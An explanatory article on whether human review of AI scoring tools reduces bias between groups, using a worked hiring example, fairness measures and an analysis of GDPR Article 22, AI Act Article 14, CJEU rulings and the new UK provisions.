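# Human supervision as a remedy for bias in AI systems

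## What human supervision of AI is and what bias means

Human supervision of an AI system means that people check its outputs and correct or stop it when something is wrong. Laws usually call this human oversight. Employers, banks, schools, welfare agencies and courts use AI systems to score or rank individuals, and some of these systems treat one group of people worse than another. Lawmakers and researchers often propose human review as the remedy, so that a person can check a score and change it before someone loses a job or a loan because of it. How much this helps depends on what the reviewer is looking for and when in the process they can act.

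A hypothetical employer has 1,000 applicants for similar jobs, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. The groups could be men and women, or nationals and foreigners. A screening tool reads every application and recommends 150 people from group A for interview (30%) and 105 from group B (21%). A recruiter sees the results and may change any of them. The numbers are invented but large enough to illustrate most of the difficulties.

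### Bias and disparity

The gap between 30% and 21% is a disparity, meaning a measured difference in outcomes or error rates between groups. Anyone with the two lists can compute it without knowing its cause. Calling the gap bias is a stronger claim, since bias is a systematic tendency to treat people worse because of their group, or to make more harmful errors about one group. *A Systematic Review on Human Roles, Solutions, and Methodological Approaches* (Hashky and Ragan, 2026) reviews 100 conference papers on reducing bias in AI and defines bias similarly, as "systematic and unfair deviations in data or algorithmic outcomes" that disadvantage particular people or groups.

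The word "systematic" excludes a tool that misreads one application in fifty at random, regardless of who applied. "Unfair" is harder to define, because people disagree about what fairness requires, including which comparison to make.

### Three measures on the same applicants

The simplest comparison is the selection ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Here it is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70. The usual threshold in the United States is 0.80, the "four-fifths rule" of the eCFR's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which four federal agencies adopted together. Enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of "adverse impact" on the group with the lower rate. The recruiter could raise the tool's ratio from 0.70 to 0.80 by adding 15 people from group B or by removing 19 people from group A. The ratio does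 not show whether those were the right people to add or remove.

The guidelines treat it as a rule of thumb. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers. With ten applicants in each group, three recommendations against two gives a ratio of 0.67, which is worse than 0.70 but means almost nothing. With 500 in each group, chance would produce a gap of nine percentage points or more only about once in a thousand times. A smaller gap can count if it is both statistically and practically significant. The agencies look first at the whole selection process, and if the final result shows no adverse impact, they will usually leave the separate steps alone. The recruiter's changes can therefore matter as much as the tool's recommendations.

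The rule's official standing is now in doubt, though its arithmetic is useful whatever happens to it. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), one of those four agencies, violate the Constitution. That opinion does not have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out, and employers can still be liable for unequal outcomes. By October the EEOC's proposal to rescind the guidelines was at the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

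Unlike the selection ratio, a comparison of error rates takes account of who could do the job. Suppose we knew which applicants were capable, meaning that they would perform well. Group A has 200 capable applicants, and the tool recommends 120 of them, along with 30 applicants who are not capable. For group B, consider two possibilities that produce the same 105 recommendations.

| | Group A | Group B, if 110 are capable | Group B, if 200 are capable |
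|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 150 of 500 | 105 of 500 | 105 of 500 |
| Capable and recommended | 120 | 66 | 75 |
| Capable but missed | 80 (40%) | 44 (40%) | 125 (62.5%) |
| Not capable but recommended | 30 (10%) | 39 (10%) | 30 (10%) |
| Share of recommendations that are right | 80% | 63% | 71% |

The selection ratio is 0.70 whether group B has 110 or 200 capable applicants, but the error rates differ. With 110, the tool misses 40% of the capable applicants in each group and wrongly recommends 10% of the others, so the groups differ in selection rates but not in these error rates. With 200, it misses 62.5% of the capable applicants in group B and 40% in group A, so it clearly makes more harmful errors about group B.

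Error rates can also conflict with one another. In the middle column, the tool is wrong about capable applicants equally often in both groups, and the same is true for incapable applicants. Yet its recommendations are right 80% of the time for group A and only 63% of the time for group B. If *p* is the share of a group that is capable, *t* the share of capable people the tool recommends, and *f* the share of the others it recommends, then the share of recommendations that are right is *tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). With *t* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.1 in both groups, lowering *p* from 0.40 to 0.22 lowers that share from 0.80 to 0.63. So if the groups differ in *p* and the tool makes any wrong recommendations, *t*, *f* and the share of right recommendations cannot all be equal across the groups. Textbooks call this an impossibility result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni,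 Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) presents it directly after six competing definitions of fairness.

In practice, nobody knows which applicants were capable. The employer will learn how its new employees perform, but nothing about the 745 people the tool passed over unless it interviews some of them anyway. Any estimate of the error gap therefore relies on a stand-in, such as the performance ratings of earlier employees, and the stand-in may itself be biased.

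The remaining comparison is between the result an applicant got and the result the same applicant would have got as a member of the other group. A tester can copy an application, change only the details that mark the group, and run it again. This comes closest to the everyday idea of discrimination, but a tool can pass the test and still recommend one group more often than the other. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues built two versions of a hiring model for an experiment on reviewers. The "generic" version used age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" version left out gender and nationality, so changing an applicant's gender could never change its answer. A model like that can still recommend 30% of one group and 21% of the other if incomes or interview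 scores differ between the groups.

It is also unclear what "the same person" means. If a woman has a gap in her employment history because she looked after children, the tester has to decide whether her male counterpart has the gap too. The result may depend on that decision.

These measures disagree because they control for different things. The selection ratio adjusts only for group size. Error rates compare people of the same ability, as far as anyone can measure it, and the swapped application changes only group membership on the form. A selection ratio of 0.70 is a good reason to investigate the tool, but it can't establish whether the tool is biased.

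### Where bias enters

Researchers discuss training data more than any other source of bias. Hashky and Ragan list several possible flaws: too few people from some groups, skewed sampling, and distortion in the measurements or in the labels that people attach to examples. If the employer trained its tool on past employees, most of them from group A, the tool had few group B careers to learn from and will probably judge group B less accurately. If past managers also rated group B's work too harshly, a tool that learns their ratings well will reproduce that harshness.

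The choice of target is easier to overlook. An employer wants good employees, but a model has to be trained to predict something measurable. In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, 528 people in Italy and Germany added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, and the hiring models learned to predict who would score in the top 30%. That is a reasonable target for a laboratory task. A real employer might choose "stayed at least two years". Even if the model predicted this accurately, the tool would disadvantage any group whose members leave more often for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work.

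Bias can also enter through inputs that state group membership directly or correlate with it. The generic models in the same experiment strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers first tried a software toolkit for reducing bias, but could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at the same time, so they removed both inputs. Accuracy in the hiring task then fell from 0.913 to 0.845. Both figures may be somewhat too high because there was no separate test data, but a drop is expected when a model loses information.

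Finally, bias can arise from how the tool is used. The employer may apply a tool built for warehouse jobs to office jobs, or treat "not recommended" as a rejection when the provider meant it as a prompt for a closer look. The recruiter may have their own preferences, or may read group B's applications more suspiciously. Hashky and Ragan note that the setting can introduce bias even when the algorithm is technically fair. Testing the tool alone would miss this unfairness because it arises after the tool has produced its output.

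### The forms supervision can take

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when its risks call for it. The paper considers oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. Because oversight must be deliberate, a recruiter who happens to notice one odd rejection is not supervising the tool in this sense unless someone has given them the task, along with the training and authority to do it.

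Supervision can happen at different times. Before deployment, someone can run old applications through the tool, compute the measures above, and reject it or send it back for changes. While the tool is in use, the recruiter can examine each recommendation before it takes effect. After a complaint, someone can reopen a rejected applicant's case. Gaudeul and colleagues classify the first as *ex ante* oversight and the other two as *ex post*.

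During use, a lot depends on what happens if the recruiter does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a gate from a switch. With a gate, often called a "human in the loop", no result takes effect until a person approves it. With a switch, or a "human on the loop", results take effect by default and a person can step in to prevent or change them. The recruiter who "may change any result" could be working with either. If the recruiter is ill for a week, a gate means the employer invites nobody to interview, while a switch means it invites the 255 people the tool picked.

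A gate ensures that a human acts before every decision, but that person may act without thinking. Baum and Laux argue that a person who must click "approve" each time, and does so without real judgment, provides no oversight, and that a well-prepared person at a switch may protect applicants better. They reserve the term "human oversight" for the switch role. This is narrower than ordinary usage, since a recruiter at a gate who weighs each case is also supervising the tool in practice.

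Gates and switches are both forms of case review, in which a person supervises decisions one at a time. The alternative is pattern monitoring, in which someone compares outcomes between groups over many decisions. An analyst might total the recommendations for each group every month, find 150 against 105, and ask for the tool to be retrained. Gaube and colleagues place pattern monitoring in a "systemic" layer, separate from the "real-time" layer where people correct single outputs. They add a "compliance" layer for staff who enforce legal and contractual obligations.

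Pattern monitoring normally comes too late to help the people whose results are analyzed. By the time the analyst finds a gap between groups, the employer has already rejected the applicants, and retraining helps only the next batch. But if the employer holds back all 1,000 results until the analyst has compared the groups, the check can still change the outcome for these applicants. Baum and Laux therefore count such a delayed batch review as real-time supervision.

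The vocabulary is not settled. European standards bodies are drafting a standard on human oversight that will cover terminology, concepts and requirements, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. The British standards body, BSI, published a draft in July 2026, listed as *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

### Who does the supervising

The EU's AI Act, the main European law on these systems, distinguishes between providers and deployers. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service. The deployer uses it under its own authority. In the example, the provider is a software company and the deployer is the employer. The recruiter is the reviewer, the person who checks the outputs and may change them. According to VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), European law gives design and information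 duties to providers and operational duties to deployers.

The work of supervision divides roughly by role. The provider controls the data and the model, so it is best placed to test the tool before sale and retrain it later. The deployer decides which jobs to use the tool for, whether the recruiter must approve each decision or only monitors the tool and can stop it, how much time each application gets, and who handles complaints. It also holds the records of final decisions, so it is the natural one to monitor overall outcomes. The reviewer sees individual cases and can do only what the provider's and deployer's choices allow.

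Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring case and found that formally appointing two overseers created a risk that each would leave the job to the other. A single recruiter who has to approve 1,000 results for hiring to proceed is part of the process they are supposed to check, and Baum and Laux recommend adding an independent person who looks at the aggregate patterns.

Even a recruiter with enough time and authority may use the tool's advice badly. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, as when the recruiter accepts all 255 recommendations without reading the applications. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system's advice even when following it would give better results. Selective adherence is the tendency to follow advice only when it fits one's prior beliefs or stereotypes. For example, a recruiter who already doubts group B accepts the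 tool's rejections of its members but overrules its recommendations of them.

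## Why a human check is expected to reduce bias

People usually make the case for human review in a sentence or two. On the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast *The Human Interface*, Johann Laux, who studies the law of oversight, describes a system that predicts who will commit a crime and gives someone a higher score because of their neighbourhood. That may be unfair to the individual, so "we want humans to look over the shoulder of the AI system" and intervene. This argument is plausible but skips several steps. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi observe in *Better together?* (2025) that legal writing has mostly overlooked how involving people is supposed to make AI decisions fairer.

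### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument needs all of the following:

1. Some bias remains after developers have done what they can to remove it.
2. A reviewer can recognise the outputs that this bias has affected.
3. The reviewer's own judgement is less biased than the system's, or biased in a different way.
4. The reviewer has the time, the authority and a motive to change those outputs.
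5. The changes, taken together, narrow the disparity between groups.

Some bias usually remains. Leaving out gender and nationality, as Gaudeul and colleagues did, does not guarantee equal results. Corrêa and colleagues point out that a provider designs its safeguards without knowing exactly where the deployer will use the system, and that the system may change once in use. The premise fails if the provider can repair the fault at its source, since checking 1,000 results by hand is then a slow substitute. It also fails if the remaining disparity isn't bias, as in the version of the hiring example where group B has only 110 capable applicants and the tool's error rates are the same for both groups. A recruiter who adds group B applicants just to level the selection rates is then choosing from 395 people, of whom 44 are capable.

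It is hard to recognise which outputs bias has affected. Suppose each group has 200 capable applicants, and the tool misses 80 of them in group A and 125 in group B. Its lower accuracy for group B means that 45 more people in that group miss out on an interview. Nothing in their applications distinguishes those 45 from the 80 in group B whom the tool would have missed anyway. Some workflows also hide the errors completely. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, distinguish a tool that makes suggestions to a human from one that screens applicants first and leaves the human to decide among those who pass. With the screening tool, the recruiter never sees the people it wrongly rejected.

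Even a biased recruiter can help if their blind spots differ from the tool's, because they may notice good applicants it overlooks. The benefit depends on the recruiter being able to approve people the tool rejects. For example, say the recruiter, reading alone, would miss half of group B's 200 capable applicants, and that these misses are unrelated to the tool's. If an applicant gets an interview whenever either the tool or the recruiter favours them, about 63 capable people lose out, compared with 125 under the tool alone. If an applicant needs approval from both, as under the screening arrangement, the recruiter's check does harm, and about 163 lose out.

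The recruiter and the tool may also share the same bias. If the tool learned from past managers' ratings and the recruiter learned the job from those managers, the tool's rejections will tend to look sensible to the recruiter. In the worst case, where the tool has already missed everyone the recruiter would miss, accepting anyone approved by either one still leaves out 100 capable people. There is also no general answer to whether people or algorithms are less biased. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) describe the literature on courts alone as large but fragmented, with researchers working from different assumptions and concepts.

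Corrêa and colleagues list the usual failures: reviewers are short of time, poorly trained, or not allowed to overrule the system. At three minutes per application, our recruiter needs 50 hours to review the 1,000 results. The recruiter may also have little motive to overrule the tool, because people will notice if an applicant it rejected is hired and performs badly, but nobody will discover a wrongful rejection that was left to stand. Even reviewers with enough time, training and authority may be poor at detecting errors, a point Corrêa and colleagues take partly from Ben Green's critique of oversight policies.

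### How the steps multiply

Because each step works only on what the previous one let through, moderate losses add up quickly. Take 100 biased outputs, and suppose that reviewers notice 60% of them, judge half of those correctly, and act on 70% of the ones they judged correctly. The share they correct is

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.21

so 21 outputs change and 79 stand. The rates are invented, but none of them describes a hopeless reviewer. Perfecting a single step doesn't rescue the result either. Reviewers who noticed every biased output would correct 35%, and reviewers who always acted on their correct judgements would correct 30%. To correct half of the biased outputs, they would need a success rate of about 80% at every step.

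Each rate here applies only to the outputs that remained after the previous step. Multiplying rates from separate studies would be riskier, because cases where bias is easy to notice may also be easy to judge.

In the hiring example, correcting 21% of the 45 extra misses sends about nine more group B applicants to interview. Group B's recommendations rise from 105 to 114, and the selection ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.76, which is still below the four-fifths threshold. Correcting all 45 would have brought the ratio to 1.

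This calculation includes only the recruiter's correct changes, but the recruiter will also change some outputs that were right. The tool correctly recommended 75 capable people from group B, and if the recruiter drops one in ten of them, seven or eight lose their interviews. The net gain shrinks from nine people to about two.

Human review can widen the disparity even when every change is correct. Suppose the recruiter drops nobody and adds 24 overlooked applicants who all deserve an interview, 15 from group A and nine from group B, perhaps because group A's career paths are more familiar. The tool alone missed 45 more capable people in group B than in group A, and after the review the difference is 51. The selection ratio falls slightly, from 0.70 to 0.69. The employer makes fewer mistakes overall, but the gap between the groups is larger, so a study that reports only how often reviewers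 improve decisions can't show whether they reduce bias.

### Other reasons to involve a person

Corrêa and colleagues give three links between human oversight and fairness: reduced bias, accountability, and empathy, which lets a person take account of someone's circumstances. Accountability and empathy can still be reasons for oversight even if the gap between groups does not change.

In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (2022), the computer scientist Reuben Binns develops the point about circumstances through the idea of individual justice, which requires assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this aim. His earlier paper, *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), explains why a better model would not be enough. A model gives everyone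 with the same features the same result. Adding features narrows the comparison group, but the result still depends on how similar people turned out. A human reviewer can consider information the model never received, or accept a mitigating reason that nobody anticipated.

Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a teacher whose student keeps doing badly. The teacher learns from the student that they are caring for siblings at home, and extends the deadlines. A grading system could have scored every piece of work accurately and still missed this. Solove and Matsumi (2024) similarly object that automated decisions rely too heavily on what people can quantify, though they add that humans often perform badly when they review algorithmic output.

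Individual justice may reduce a disparity, leave it unchanged or increase it. If hardship is more common in group B and recruiters take it into account, more group B applicants will get through. But Binns warns that people may apply human judgement unevenly, which creates another inequity. A recruiter who telephones group A applicants to ask about gaps in their employment, but accepts the tool's rejection of group B applicants with the same gaps, gives individual consideration only to group A.

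The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, lets people subject to certain automated decisions obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the result. Such a hearing can correct mistakes, but applicants seem to want one for other reasons too. Wang and colleagues showed 1,919 US job seekers eight pairs of hypothetical hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather face. The systems differed in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and which safeguards they offered.

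Job seekers were about 16 percentage points more likely to choose a system if it offered human re-review after a rejection. The effect was about the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. If people valued re-review only for correcting errors, the effect should have been larger in systems that made more of them, so the result is consistent with people valuing a hearing partly for its own sake. Wang and colleagues note that job seekers may instead have doubted an appeal would work in a system that made so many mistakes.

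The accountability argument for human review is that a named person or organisation can answer for a decision, whereas an AI system can't owe compensation or be deterred by the threat of liability. This holds even if the reviewer never changes a result, but the arrangement can be unfair to the reviewer. Laux draws on Madeleine Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which a person absorbs the blame for a failure of the technology, much as the front of a car absorbs a collision. For example, a recruiter with three minutes per application could be blamed for errors they had little chance of preventing.

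### Two rulings from the EU's highest court

Corrêa and colleagues trace the legal link between human intervention and fairness to two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). One of them, *Ligue des droits humains* (2022, case C-817/19), concerned passenger name records, the booking data of airline passengers. Under an EU directive, a national unit checks these data against databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Staff then review each match individually before the unit passes it to the authorities.

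The court observed that the automated step has "a fairly substantial margin of error", partly because the data are unverified. It held that authorities may not take a decision that significantly affects a person based only on an automated match. Human review must remove as many false matches as possible. It must also exclude discriminatory results, even though the criteria themselves must not discriminate, directly or indirectly. The court implicitly assumed that a properly designed system can still produce some biased results.

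The directive rules out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human review. The court added that such technology could make the individual review redundant, since it might be impossible to understand why a program had produced a match. It also said that the unit must have the staff and resources to carry out its reviews. According to a May 2023 article on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, the court required clear rules to guide reviewers and held that the system's appropriateness essentially depends on their verification working properly.

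Requiring this of reviewers doesn't show that they can do it. The arrangement also suits airports better than hiring. Airport staff review only the positive matches, which makes sense when the harm to passengers comes from false matches. A recruiter who checked only the tool's recommendations would never see the capable candidates it didn't recommend.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) judgment, case C-634/21, is usually called Schufa after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy, and said that its clients made the decisions. The German court hearing her case saw a gap in the law's protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain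 a decision made by the lender, which could not itself explain the score because it had not calculated it.

The CJEU ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly on" it, according to the data policy think tank CIPL (2024). The court relied on the German court's account of how heavily lenders depend on the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Scoring can therefore count as an automated decision even when someone else formally makes the final one.

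Corrêa and colleagues read Schufa as saying that human involvement must be significant and able to influence the outcome if the process is to be fair. That is a reasonable inference, but the link to fairness is looser than in the passenger case because the question in Schufa was where the decision had been made. The connection to bias comes mainly from a GDPR recital quoted in the judgment. The recital lists human intervention among the safeguards a person should have, and separately says organisations should use technical and organisational measures to prevent discriminatory effects, without saying that human intervention will prevent them. The AI Act connects human oversight to bias more closely, since Article 14 directs oversight at risks to fundamental rights, which include non-discrimination.

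### Why looking fair is not evidence of less bias

People tend to find a decision fairer when a human has reviewed it. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) report two experiments with 7,651 participants in total. Participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation and then made the final decision. They rated the algorithm alone as less fair than the human alone. Adding a human reviewer eliminated this gap, even when the reviewer barely scrutinised the recommendation. The gap closed fully among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

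The result for minimal scrutiny is the most informative, because a reviewer who glances at a recommendation will catch fewer biased outputs than one who studies the file. If ratings had tracked the quality of the check, they should have fallen when it became perfunctory. An earlier abstract of the study, from the Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics (ACLE, 2025), also reports that even low human involvement fully closed the gap. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight may make a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate.

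The ratings seem to rest partly on what people assume about accuracy. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, three members of the same team, had found in an earlier study, *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, that the perceived advantage of human judges came more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from whether the parties could have their say. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach likewise found in *Fair governance with humans and machines* that differences in assumed accuracy partly explained the fairness ratings in policing, school admissions and refugee placement. If so, a high rating for human review partly reflects the assumption that reviewers catch errors, and can't serve as evidence that they do.

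Perceived fairness can also change when the decisions do not. *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) found that sufficiently individual reasons largely closed the gap in perceived fairness between automated and human decisions. An agency could attach such reasons to every refusal without changing any outcome, so the disparity in its decisions would stay the same.

A human reviewer does not always make a process seem as fair as a fully human one. The literature review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) describes a study in which oversight raised the perceived fairness of algorithmic decisions, but participants still rated purely human decisions higher. Wang and colleagues cite a lending experiment in which adding a human supervisor made no difference to perceived fairness. Some of this variation may come from the wording, since saying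 that a human "decides" is a stronger promise than saying that a human "supervises".

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, involving a human in the decision influenced job seekers' choices about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. An independent bias audit, the only feature that directly addressed differences between groups, had the smallest effect of any safeguard, at about seven percentage points. An employer that wanted to please applicants would therefore add a recruiter before paying for an audit, whether or not the recruiter reduced the disparity. Laux warns that if the human is ineffective, the extra trust is misplaced. That trust may also do some harm, because people who believe someone has properly checked their rejection have less reason to challenge it.

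## What the law asks of human reviewers

The main laws on human review place almost all their duties on organisations, not on the reviewers themselves. Under the GDPR, its UK counterpart and Colorado's new act on automated decisions, enough human involvement exempts a decision from the special rules, so an employer can avoid those rules by showing that a person really decided. The EU's AI Act instead requires human oversight of every high-risk system, even if a person takes each final decision.

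| | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Colorado act and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | A significant decision based solely on automated processing | Supply or use of a high-risk system | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | An output that materially influences a consequential decision |
| Who must act | The organisation that decides | Provider and deployer | The organisation that decides | Mainly the deployer |
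| What the reviewer must be able to do | Intervene after the decision | Understand, monitor, override and stop the system | Intervene after the decision | Reconsider a rejection without help from AI |
| What counts as proof | No specific test, only a general duty to demonstrate compliance | Technical documentation and logs | No specific test, only a general duty to demonstrate compliance | To escape the duty: evidence of other information considered, time, authority and expertise |

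### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. It must then provide safeguards, normally including access to a human who can reconsider the result.

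The word "solely" gives employers an obvious way to avoid the rule. If a recruiter clicks "approve" on all 1,000 results, the employer can say that a human made each decision. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this is hard to police because nobody has settled how much human involvement is enough, and an outsider can almost never prove whether a human actually made a given decision.

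The Schufa judgment makes it harder to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a human reviewer, because a score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude from this that an employer could meet its oversight duties under the AI Act by assigning a trained recruiter who knows about automation bias, and still be making automated decisions under Article 22. The EU's data protection authorities were more hopeful in a 2021 joint opinion, which suggested that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for the Article 22 right. The two positions are compatible if "qualified" means that the reviewer's judgement really determines the result.

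It is less clear how a court would establish that a recruiter depended on the tool. A recruiter who accepts 995 of its 1,000 results may be depending on it, but someone who read every application carefully might agree just as often with a good tool. The agreement rate is suggestive at best without some record of what the recruiter read.

### Article 14 of the AI Act, clause by clause

The AI Act's oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include those used for hiring, credit scoring, education and public benefits. The European Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market to fall into this category. A provider can decide that a listed system is not high-risk, for instance because it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a system meant only to support a decision may still sway it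 through automation bias, and that no authority checks the provider's assessment in advance. This exemption is narrower for tools that score people, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles individuals.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amended the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. An EU employer therefore has about a year to comply, but Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018.

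Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, in the text consolidated to July 2026, requires providers to design systems that people can "effectively" oversee while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Legislators thus expected some risk to remain for the reviewer to deal with. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider builds them in or identifies them for the deployer to carry out.

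Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable the overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". A selection ratio of 0.70 might be none of these. If the hiring tool produced the same ratio in the provider's own tests, it is performing as expected.
- (b) Remain aware of automation bias.
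- (c) Interpret the output correctly. A recruiter needs to know, for example, whether a score of 70 means a 70% chance of good performance or a rank above 70% of applicants.
- (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output in a particular case.
- (e) Intervene in its operation or halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

Clauses (d) and (e) describe powers, but the Act does not specify how often anyone should use them. An employer could satisfy the list either by having a recruiter approve each result before it takes effect or simply by giving the recruiter a way to intervene.

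Paragraph 5 of Article 14 is stricter but covers only remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. No other part of the article sets a number of reviewers. Like the checks on airline passengers, this requirement guards only against false matches. EU or national law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum where legislators consider it disproportionate.

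Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the "necessary" competence, training and authority, and to support them in it. The article does not quantify "necessary", so it leaves open whether a recruiter gets three minutes per application or fifteen, and whether they can overrule the tool without risk to their career. If the employer reads Article 26 narrowly, a reviewer with all the powers in Article 14 may have little practical chance to use them.

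### Can the law require awareness?

According to Laux and Ruschemeier, clause (b) appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one the Act mentions. They doubt that regulators can enforce the clause. Awareness is a state of mind, and the duty is only to "enable" it. A provider might conclude that a paragraph in the manual is enough and that it isn't responsible for what overseers make of the warning.

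They reject that reading because paragraph 1 requires oversight to be effective. A warning that changes nobody's behaviour doesn't make oversight more effective, so someone has to check whether the measures work. If that is right, actual automation bias among the reviewers could be evidence that the provider or deployer had failed in its duty, and a provider could face a substantial fine.

It is hard to prove that automation bias occurred. A recruiter who accepts one bad recommendation may have trusted the tool too much, or may have read the file carefully and made the same mistake independently. Psychologists establish the bias through experiments covering many decisions, and Laux and Ruschemeier think that re-enacting a workplace as an experiment after a complaint would usually cost too much. Standard tests of individual susceptibility might help one day, but psychologists still dispute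 how well the nearest existing model, the Implicit Association Test for unconscious prejudice, predicts behaviour.

The remaining option is expert testimony about working conditions. An expert could look at what the reviewers learned about automation bias and check the time stamps on their decisions. The time stamps would expose the worst cases, such as a recruiter who approved 1,000 results in 50 minutes, spending three seconds on each. They would be much less useful for judging a recruiter who took 50 hours, because slow approval may be just as uncritical.

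Another problem is that the provider has the duty but controls only some of the causes of automation bias. Psychologists link the bias to interface design, which the provider controls, but also to fatigue, workload, training, task complexity and whether people have to answer for outcomes, most of which depend on the employer. Article 26(2) does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that "necessary" training and support should be read together with Article 14, so that deployers must address the causes within their control. They call this reading plausible. Even then, a duty limited to awareness would miss some useful measures, such as a lighter workload, which can make over-reliance less likely without making anyone more aware of it.

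Because the Act names automation bias but not algorithm aversion, it may also make reviewers too distrustful of AI recommendations. A provider worried about fines has an incentive to design systems that encourage distrust. If recruiters then reject good recommendations, this harms both the employer and the applicants. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have accepted this harm to keep decisions in human hands. The effect on bias between groups could go either way, depending on which applicants' recommendations the distrustful recruiter rejects.

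They propose that the technical standards supporting the Act should refer to current research on automation bias, so that the required measures change as the evidence does. The most demanding version would require organisations to test their own oversight arrangements empirically. They expect the cost to deter legislators and standards bodies, so they offer a checklist vetted by psychologists as a cheaper option. A checklist would be easier to enforce, but it would still document the conditions of review without measuring the results.

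### Whose idea of fairness binds the reviewer

Even perfect evidence about a reviewer's attention would not show whether they reached the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier illustrate this with an example from Langer, Baum and Schlicker about a hiring tool. The provider declares that the tool selects every group at a rate at least 80% of the highest group's. A reviewer finds that it has selected 30% of the women and 40% of the men. The women's rate is only 75% of the men's, so the result is unfair by the provider's own standard.

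But if ten women and ten men applied, those rates mean three women and four men. The employer may reasonably think that a difference of one person isn't evidence of bias. Is the reviewer bound by the provider's 80%, by the employer's opinion, or by something else?

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the provider's figure does not bind the reviewer, who should apply EU non-discrimination law because Article 14 exists to protect fundamental rights. That is probably correct legally, but it doesn't help reviewers much in practice. They note that this body of law has relied less on statistics than on context and judicial intuition, so a recruiter who computes 0.75 in a few seconds cannot easily predict how a court would judge it.

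This also makes awareness harder to enforce. If the reviewer lets the 0.75 stand, an expert would have to decide whether the reviewer relied too much on the tool or made a defensible judgement about small numbers, and the answer depends on the expert's idea of fairness. The problem is most severe in court proceedings, where, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, the only test of whether a decision was correct is another legal procedure. It is milder for factual errors. If the tool overlooked a degree that an applicant has, everyone can agree that the output was wrong.

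### The UK test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 it replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The old article prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects, subject to the same three exceptions as in the EU. The new articles generally let an organisation make such decisions on other legal grounds too, including its own legitimate interests, as long as it provides safeguards.

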